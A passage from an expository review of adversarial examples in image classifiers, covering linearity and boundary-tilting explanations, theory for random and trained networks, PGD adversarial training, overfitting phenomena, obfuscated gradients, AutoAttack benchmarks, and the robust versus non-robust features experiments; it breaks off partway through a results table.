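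Two other proposed remedies did no better. One was generative training, in which a model learns what the inputs look like and might therefore become less confident on unusual ones. A generative model with a clean error of 0.88% misclassified 97.5% of attacked digits. The other was averaging the predictions of several networks, which would help if the networks made different mistakes. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, had an error of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. All twelve had learned from clean images, and averaging did not remove any weaknesses they shared.

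The paper also uses that shared weakness to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, any large enough change that points broadly along the gradient will fool the network. Adversarial examples then fill wide regions rather than small pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit steadily along its FGSM direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a broad range of ε.

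Different models also tend to agree on which wrong label to give. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they ran a linear softmax classifier and the RBF network on adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network. When both the maxout network and the model being compared with it were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3% of the time. If wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, agreement by chance would be about 11%. The higher figure for the linear classifier fits the hypothesis. But the RBF network also agreed far more often than chance, which the researchers attributed to a linear component in its behaviour. Models could also agree because they have all learned the same fragile but predictive patterns in the images.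 Later experiments supported this explanation, which does not rely on linearity.

### Does high dimension make linear models fragile?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the first step of the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that the shift w·r grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome, as long as weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two then stays constant.

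They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels through interpolation and training a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. Getting an SVM to misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels made almost no difference to how visible the attack was.

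Whether the original argument works depends on how well the weights align with the images. Suppose every pixel is +0.5 or −0.5 and every weight is +0.05 or −0.05. If the signs agree at all 784 pixels, the score is 19.6, and an attacker needs ε = 0.5 to bring it to zero. The required ε is the same at 40,000 pixels. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and a typical score is only 0.7, while ‖w‖₁ is still 39.2, so ε = 0.018 is enough. At 40,000 pixels, the required ε falls to 0.0025. High dimension therefore helps the attacker when the score on real images is small compared with the largest score the weights could produce. The enlarged digits were no easier to attack because interpolation mostly repeats the existing pattern at a finer scale, which preserves the alignment.

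Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a similar comparison with deep networks and images that had real detail. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed D but kept the content the same. Across the architectures they tried, the distortion an attack needed to reach a fixed success rate fell as resolution rose. This supports a role for dimension in deep networks, though they leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

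Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel in the right half equally. An attacker must turn the right half grey to cross the decision boundary, and a person sees that change at once. A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions can therefore be robust, so linearity alone is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

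### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation starts from the fact that images of one kind vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance without changing the labels of many real images, but the more it tilts, the closer it comes to all of them.

Suppose two classes differ along one axis, where the variance is 1, and hardly vary along a second axis, where it is 10⁻⁶. A boundary at right angles to the first axis is as far from the class centres as possible. Tanay and Griffin calculate that, for normally distributed data, increasing the boundary's tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but shrinks the distance from a class centre to the boundary by a factor of about six. With still more tilt, the distance can become arbitrarily small, and test accuracy may barely change.

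In their experiments, overfitting produced the tilt, which they measured as the angle between the SVM's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With a strong penalty on large weights, the angle was about 5% of a right angle, and the adversarial changes looked like a faint 3 turning into a 7. With a weak penalty, the angle was 92% of a right angle. Training error approached zero, test error rose, and the adversarial changes became small and noise-like, similar to those that fool GoogLeNet. An intermediate penalty gave the lowest test error.

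Tanay and Griffin conjecture from this resemblance that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. They have no experiment on deep networks to support this, and they show that the remedy is unreliable even for linear models. When they rescaled the pixels before training, as practitioners often do, an SVM tuned for the best accuracy had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of 95% of a right angle. Transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data is also evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation, since networks that had each overfitted their own half should have different faults. A tilted boundary can still be perfectly flat, and a gradient step will cross it, so Tanay and Griffin disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues only about why the boundary lies so close to the data.

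### One step is enough in a random network

For networks with random weights there are proofs. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x),

a network with N hidden units, random weight vectors w_j of length about 1, random signs a_j, and an activation function ψ such as ReLU. Inputs have length √D, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The sign of f(x) is the label.

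Their argument rests on three facts, each true with high probability. The output f(x) has roughly constant size as D grows, the length of its gradient does too, and the gradient hardly changes as long as the input moves much less than √D. Within that range f is almost linear, so a step of length s along the gradient changes the output by about s times the gradient's length. A step of constant length is therefore enough to reverse the output's sign, and its size relative to the input is of order 1/√D. This is the case of unrelated signs from the worked example, where the terms of the score mostly cancel and the attacker can line them up. Bubeck and colleagues present the result as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. Their step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and their ReLU theorem requires rather more hidden units than inputs, but fewer than a bound that grows almost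 exponentially with a power of D.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended this to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). The relative size of the change is again about 1/√D, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with depth. But they also prove that a random network whose depth grows polynomially with D computes a nearly constant function, so an attack can barely change its output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks.

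These theorems are about very wide networks. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where d_max is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and d_max = 1,000, the required width is more than 10²⁰⁰, so no real network meets the condition as stated. However, mathematicians rarely try to make such constants realistic, and experiments by Bubeck and colleagues found the same behaviour in random networks of practical size. The more serious limitation is that the theorems cover random networks, while the networks people deploy are trained. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity.

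### Training can prefer a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a result about trained networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the ordinary logistic or exponential loss. Earlier work had shown where it leads once the network labels every training example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles on a solution that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

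minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Training thus tends to find small weights that fit the data. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a decision boundary far from the data. Vardi and colleagues show that for a ReLU network, small weights can mean a boundary close to the data.

Their illustration has D training points, each with a single nonzero coordinate of size √D, half of them labelled "+" and half "−". If D = 784, that coordinate is 28. One network that fits these points has a hidden unit for each, with a negative constant that keeps the unit's output at zero unless the input is close to its point. No change with an ℓ2 norm below 14 alters a label. A second network drops the constants and halves the weights. It gives exactly the same outputs on the training points, and training favours it because its weights are smaller. But without the constants,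 a small change towards any unit's point activates that unit. An attacker can flip a "+" example by adding 0.143 to each of the 392 coordinates that belong to the "−" examples, a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 2.8. As in FGSM, many small changes add up, here because training removed the constants that would have blocked them.

The general theorem covers n nearly orthogonal training points of length √D, with a substantial share of each label. A network exists that resists changes of a size proportional to √D, but gradient flow reaches one in which a single change of size about √(D/n), either added or subtracted, flips the predicted label of every training example. This result holds for any network width. The assumptions limit n to less than D, but in experiments on synthetic data with up to D^1.5 points, one small change still flipped the predictions for all the examples closest to the boundary,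 which made up at least 92% of the total.

That theorem covers training points, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to fresh examples drawn from K clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. Given at least K(ln D)² training examples, or about 44 per cluster when D = 784, gradient flow finds a network with low test error. A single change of size about √(D/K) still flips almost all test examples, even though a network exists that withstands changes of √D/8. Near a given input, the robust network responds only to movement along one cluster's direction, while the trained network responds to all K directions, as a linear classifier would. The harmful change depends on the clusters, not the particular network, so it transfers to every network this training could produce.

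This is the closest theoretical result to the 2014 claim. It also shows that a classifier can be fragile without overfitting, contrary to what Tanay and Griffin's conjecture would suggest. The hypothesis class contains a nearly perfect robust classifier, but ordinary training finds a fragile one instead. The result does not apply to adversarial training, which minimizes a different loss. The data are also far simpler than photographs, since with high probability a single linear boundary separates the two labels.

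A change in the network's design can reverse the conclusion. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks for clustered data if the hidden units use a polynomial version of ReLU. Their own theorem concerns how fast gradient descent converges when two ReLU units are trained on two points, −1 and 1, for which the most robust threshold is 0. Gradient descent with finite steps approaches 0, but the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. If it is 0.1 after ten thousand steps, it will be 0.05 after about a hundred million. They think a larger network is unlikely to be faster, but they have proved the rate only for this one.

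Measurements on trained image classifiers support one part of the linear explanation and complicate another. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and random mixtures of the directions usually met a boundary at a similar distance. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions around an image rather than small pockets, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. But adversarial training, which made the networks more robust by moving the boundaries further away, also made the boundaries more nearly linear, so a flat boundary cannot in itself be what makes a network fragile.

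## Adversarial training with many gradient steps

FGSM tests one point in each perturbation set, so a network can learn to classify that point correctly and still fail at others. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks against a stronger attack. They started from the objective that robust training should minimize:

min over θ of E[ max over z in U(x) of loss(θ, z, y) ],

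where E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from P. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the worst z for the current weights. The trainer solves the outer one by choosing weights for which even the worst z has a low loss. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. RERM is an idealized version of the same procedure.

A low value of this objective would guarantee low robust error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network misclassifies z, that probability is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2 = 0.693. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would therefore limit robust error to about 10%. But this guarantee requires the true inner maximum, and an attack only finds a point with a high loss, which may not be the highest.

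### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from a random point z in U(x). It computes the gradient of the loss at z and moves every coordinate by a small step s in the direction of the gradient's sign. If that takes z outside U(x), it returns to the nearest permitted point, and then it repeats the whole procedure:

z ← Π( z + s·sign(∇_z loss(θ, z, y)) ).

Π projects back onto U(x). For an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. FGSM is a single step of size ε starting at x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already used the repeated step without a random start in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

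Take an input with two coordinates, x = (0.50, 0.50), with the correct label "+" and ε = 0.1. Let the score be

0.55 − x₁ + 20(x₂ − 0.47)²,

with a positive score meaning "+". The attacker wants a lower score, so it always raises x₁, and it lowers x₂ whenever x₂ is above 0.47. With s = 0.04 and a random start at (0.53, 0.55), two steps are enough:

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
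| Original input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.068 | + |
| Random start | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.148 | + |
| After step 1 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.012 | + |
| After step 2, before projection | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.060 | − |
| After step 2 and projection | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.050 | − |
| FGSM from the original input | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.048 | + |

FGSM starts in the right direction but overshoots in x₂, where the score curves upwards again, and the label survives.

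PGD can still get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at its neighbours but lower than elsewhere in U(x). To test how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Robust error counts those points too, so the conjecture, even if correct, would imply protection only against gradient-based attackers and would not bound robust error.

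### Why the trainer can use the attacked image

The worst z depends on the weights, which seems to make the slope of the worst-case loss hard to compute. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, removes the difficulty. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one example. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single point z* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ loss(θ, z*, y).

The trainer can therefore treat z* as a fixed training example and take an ordinary gradient step. A small change in the weights moves z*, but this hardly affects the loss, which is already at its maximum at z*. In the one-weight model with w = 2, x = 0.5, y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the worst input is 0.4. The slope of the loss in w at that input is −0.124, the same as the slope of the worst-case loss, ln(1 + e^(−0.4w)). At the clean input, the slope is −0.134.

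Networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units have a kink at zero, though training almost never lands exactly on it. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. A training step then lowers the loss at that point, but may not lower it at a worse point elsewhere in U(x).

The paper's proof also has a gap. According to the paper, the gradient at any maximizer gives a direction that lowers φ, but this can fail when several points tie for the maximum. Suppose the loss is θ at one point and −θ at another, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, any step lowers one loss and raises the other, so φ rises. Nevertheless, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in the experiments.

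### The results of 2017

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with 40 gradient steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 6.4% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with the attacker's best of 20 random starts.

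Only 3 of the 32 filters in the MNIST network's first layer were active, and each had a single nonzero weight, so the layer just cut off pixel values below a threshold. This erases small changes to the black background of a digit. It is less useful for photographs because their intermediate shades carry information.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8/255, which has become the standard perturbation size for that data set, and seven attack steps of 2/255 during training. The table gives accuracies for the same wide network after three kinds of training.

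| Training | Clean images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was the most robust of the three against FGSM, but PGD fooled it on every image.

Network size also affected accuracy. A version with layers a tenth as wide reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks had good accuracy after ordinary training but predicted the same digit for every image when trained on PGD examples. A hypothesis class that contains an accurate classifier can evidently be too small to contain one that is also robust.

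### Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

The network trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, even though the attack is supposed to make images harder to classify. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step is so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of changes. Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked if the network classified an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it didn't. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014.

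They recommended one-step attacks that do not use the true label, but this does not remove the underlying weakness. Their ImageNet network, trained on such attacks, had 73.9% accuracy against them at ε = 16/255 and 1.5% against an iterated version. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack has no access to the true label, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step examples.

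Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM training in *Fast is better than free* because it is so much cheaper than PGD. They found that its failure can come on suddenly. Accuracy under PGD climbs at first and then drops to 0%, even on the training images, which they named catastrophic overfitting. They suggested that the network adapts to a very restricted set of changes, since FGSM from a clean image moves nearly every coordinate by exactly ε and never by anything in between. Their repair was to start from a random point in the perturbation set, take one signed step and clip the result. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this gave the following accuracies:

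| Start | Step size | Clean images | 50-step PGD, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The last row fits their explanation, because a step of 2ε pushes every coordinate to the edge of the permitted range, wherever it started.

The paper claims that this method is as effective as PGD training. The method's best robust accuracy matches the 45.8% that PGD training reached in 2017, but PGD training with the same modern speed-ups reached 50.69%. The speed-ups also account for most of the time saved. Training to 45% robust accuracy took 6 minutes with the repaired FGSM and 17 minutes with accelerated PGD, while a full run of the original PGD code took about 83 hours.

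A random start also only postpones the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) both report that it delays the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), robustness depends on whether training can recover from a collapse. Plain FGSM training from clean images stayed robust if the trainer switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. Larger perturbations make the problem worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that at ε = 12/255, networks trained with the random start had 61.65% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under strong attacks.

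### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD for too long can raise robust error on test images, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling, or at least doesn't rise, long after the network fits the training data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, test error under 10-step PGD reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first planned learning-rate cut, halfway through training. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this problem develops slowly, affects even networks trained against strong attacks, and shows up only on new images.

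Stopping training at the best point was enough to match most of the improved training algorithms published since 2017. The best known of these, TRADES, balances the loss on clean images against the loss on attacked ones and had a reported error of 43.4% on attacked images. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at the test set, which makes their result look slightly better than it is. But the two methods still performed about equally in later tests with stronger attacks, where their model's accuracy on attacked images was 53.42% and that of TRADES was 53.08%.

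They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images. Only a method that added images without human labels clearly beat early stopping. A network can thus have a low robust error on its training sample, as RERM requires, but a much higher one on new images.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Many defences looked stronger than PGD training until researchers tested them with better attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains a large share of these cases. The original tests used attacks that follow gradients, and the defences had made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

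Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. The rounded value is constant except at jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. Yet changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues therefore kept the rounding when computing the network's output but left it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to find adversarial examples. Other defences change the image at random before classifying it, and against these the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A third group runs such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and the attacker has to rewrite the problem in different variables.

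"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients were PGD training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the cascade method, a relative of adversarial training, which kept 15% at half that ε.

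The paper also lists warning signs that a defence's gradients are misleading. These include one-step attacks beating iterated ones, random search finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and attacks sometimes failing even with no limit on the size of the change. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers were wrong to start treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, since some defences with misleading gradients show none of them.

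The natural response was to require adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to attack them adaptively. They found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

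### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated minimum standard for testing robustness. It counts an image as misclassified if any of four attacks succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it.

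The two PGD versions use different losses because scaling up a network's scores can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first label is correct. The cross-entropy loss is 0.0185. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the loss becomes so small that a computer rounds both it and its gradient to zero. The other loss divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which gives (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 before and after the multiplication. One published CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 79.67% against the cross-entropy version and 40.22% against the full AutoAttack.

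Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of the 2017 networks fell only slightly, to 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10.

As with FGSM, these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. For some MNIST networks, robust accuracy can also be bounded from below or calculated exactly. One network trained to be provably robust at ε = 0.3 has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy of a small network trained with PGD, at ε = 0.1, as 96.7%, about one percentage point below the estimate from a PGD attack. They could not do the same for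 networks trained on larger data sets, or even for their MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, because the calculation took too long.

*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard, which also accepts results from adaptive attacks. MeanSparse, a method from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), shows why adaptive attacks are needed. It adds an operation to already trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal signals. This raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench now lists the modified network at 73.10%, because an attack that approximates the gradient of the new operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done for other defences, fools the network more often than AutoAttack does. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the corrected accuracy is 42.25%, also slightly below that of the unmodified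 network.

### Generated images and the present record

The unmodified CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). It classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it as still in first place as of June 2026.

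Much of the improvement since 2017 comes from generated training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and repeated passes over them lead to robust overfitting. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, can supply as many more labelled images as the trainer's budget allows. The record network used 300 million of them, mixed with real images at a ratio of seven to one. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, more than the previous record. This fits the theory that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. But a PAC guarantee assumes independent draws from P, and generated images come from a model of P, so the guarantee does not cover this kind of training.

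To find out how far more data and computing could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

loss = A/(number of weights)^a + B/(number of images)^b + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. With a perfect image generator, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, from networks that all have the same basic architecture. The fit proved useful at realistic amounts of compute, where it indicated that the previous record network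 was too large for its data. A network with less than a third as many weights then beat it by about one point with the same training compute.

Robustness on ImageNet is usually measured at a smaller perturbation, ε = 4/255. In the 2020 tests by Croce and Hein, an adversarially trained network scored 63.4% on clean images and 27.6% under AutoAttack. By 2024 the top leaderboard score was 59.56%, according to Amini and colleagues. They report 62.12% with MeanSparse, but the corrections on both CIFAR sets give reason to doubt the gain.

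Robust networks also remain less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones, which get nearly all of CIFAR-10 right. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with leading ordinary classifiers, calls this difference the "hidden accuracy cost" of robustness. All these scores apply to one norm and one perturbation size. When *Auto-ART* (2026) took the worst result over several norms for ten models, robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training among the few defences that survive adaptive attacks, but notes that its protection does not carry over to other kinds of change.

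### What people see in the attacked images

The predicted ceiling of 90% raises the question of whether a perfect score is possible. Three members of the scaling study's team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The study classed 727 of the images as invalid because people could no longer reliably recognize the original object. On 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, for instance because the attack had made one animal look like another.

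On this evidence, the assumption that every z in U(x) keeps the label of x fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at the standard ε, and a network that kept the original label on them would label them differently from people. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three labellers is a small number. The attack also targeted the network rather than people, so the human figure doesn't measure people's accuracy against changes designed to fool them.

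*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined whether robust ImageNet networks also group images into categories as people do. It studied networks trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255, along with 17 others from the leaderboard, and found that robustness alone does not guarantee human-like categories.

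## Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images

The change that makes a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon looks like noise to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such changes contain information that helps classify real images. They altered each training image until a network assigned it to another class, relabelled it with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the results. The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, which it could not have done if the changes were meaningless.

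### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A measure of how furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a faint pattern of pixels that has no name. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the correct label:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

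It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

E[ min over z in U(x) of y·f(z) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an adversary can push its average correlation with the label below zero.

Suppose an input has two coordinates and ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an attack can lower this only to 0.7. The second coordinate is always 0.05 times the label. After scaling, its usefulness is 1, but an attacker can lower this to −1 by moving the coordinate from 0.05 to −0.05, or the reverse. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate has 100% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first has 90% for both.

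### Random and fixed relabelling

For the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image x they chose a target class t and used 100 steps of PGD to solve

minimize loss(θ, z, t) subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5.

The limit allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. The altered image z, labelled t, then replaced the original. In the random version, they chose t with equal probability from all the classes. In the fixed version, t was always the next class on the list, so bird images were labelled "cat" and cat images "deer". They trained new networks from scratch on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment at ε = 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups.

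| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The second column is harder to judge because more than half of the ImageNet classes in the restricted set are kinds of dog. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% for the random version and 33.4% for the fixed one.

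Fixed relabelling gives lower accuracy than random relabelling but is the stricter test. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling makes its correlation with the new label zero, and an attack that shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the new label raises the correlation to 0.1. A network could learn the ordinary difference between cats and dogs from this small correlation, without using any non-robust features. Fixed relabelling labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", so the correlation starts at −1 and the same attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that relied on the visible content would then learn the wrong labels and do worse than chance on the test images.

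Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling. The total to compare with the first figure is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses, which is for Restricted ImageNet. The leak could also be larger than measured, since nonlinear robust features might add to it. Non-robust features therefore explain only part of the result with random relabelling, while the result with fixed relabelling shows no sign of a leak.

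Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the network from the fixed version gave clean test images the shifted label used in training, such as "deer" for a cat. It gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. When they made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5%. Changes of the same size had barely affected the adversarially trained network's predictions, so they carried little information about the target class, and the new network learned almost nothing from them.

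### A data set built from a robust network

If fragile patterns in the data make networks fragile, removing those patterns should help. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded the outputs g(x) of its last hidden layer for each training image x. They then started from another training image, chosen at random, and changed it by gradient descent to

minimize ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r.

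The resulting image x_r received the label of x. Since the starting image had nothing to do with x, any pattern that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label. A second data set, built the same way from an ordinary network, served as a control. Its images still looked like the unrelated starting images. The table shows the results on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks limited in the ℓ2 norm.

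| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
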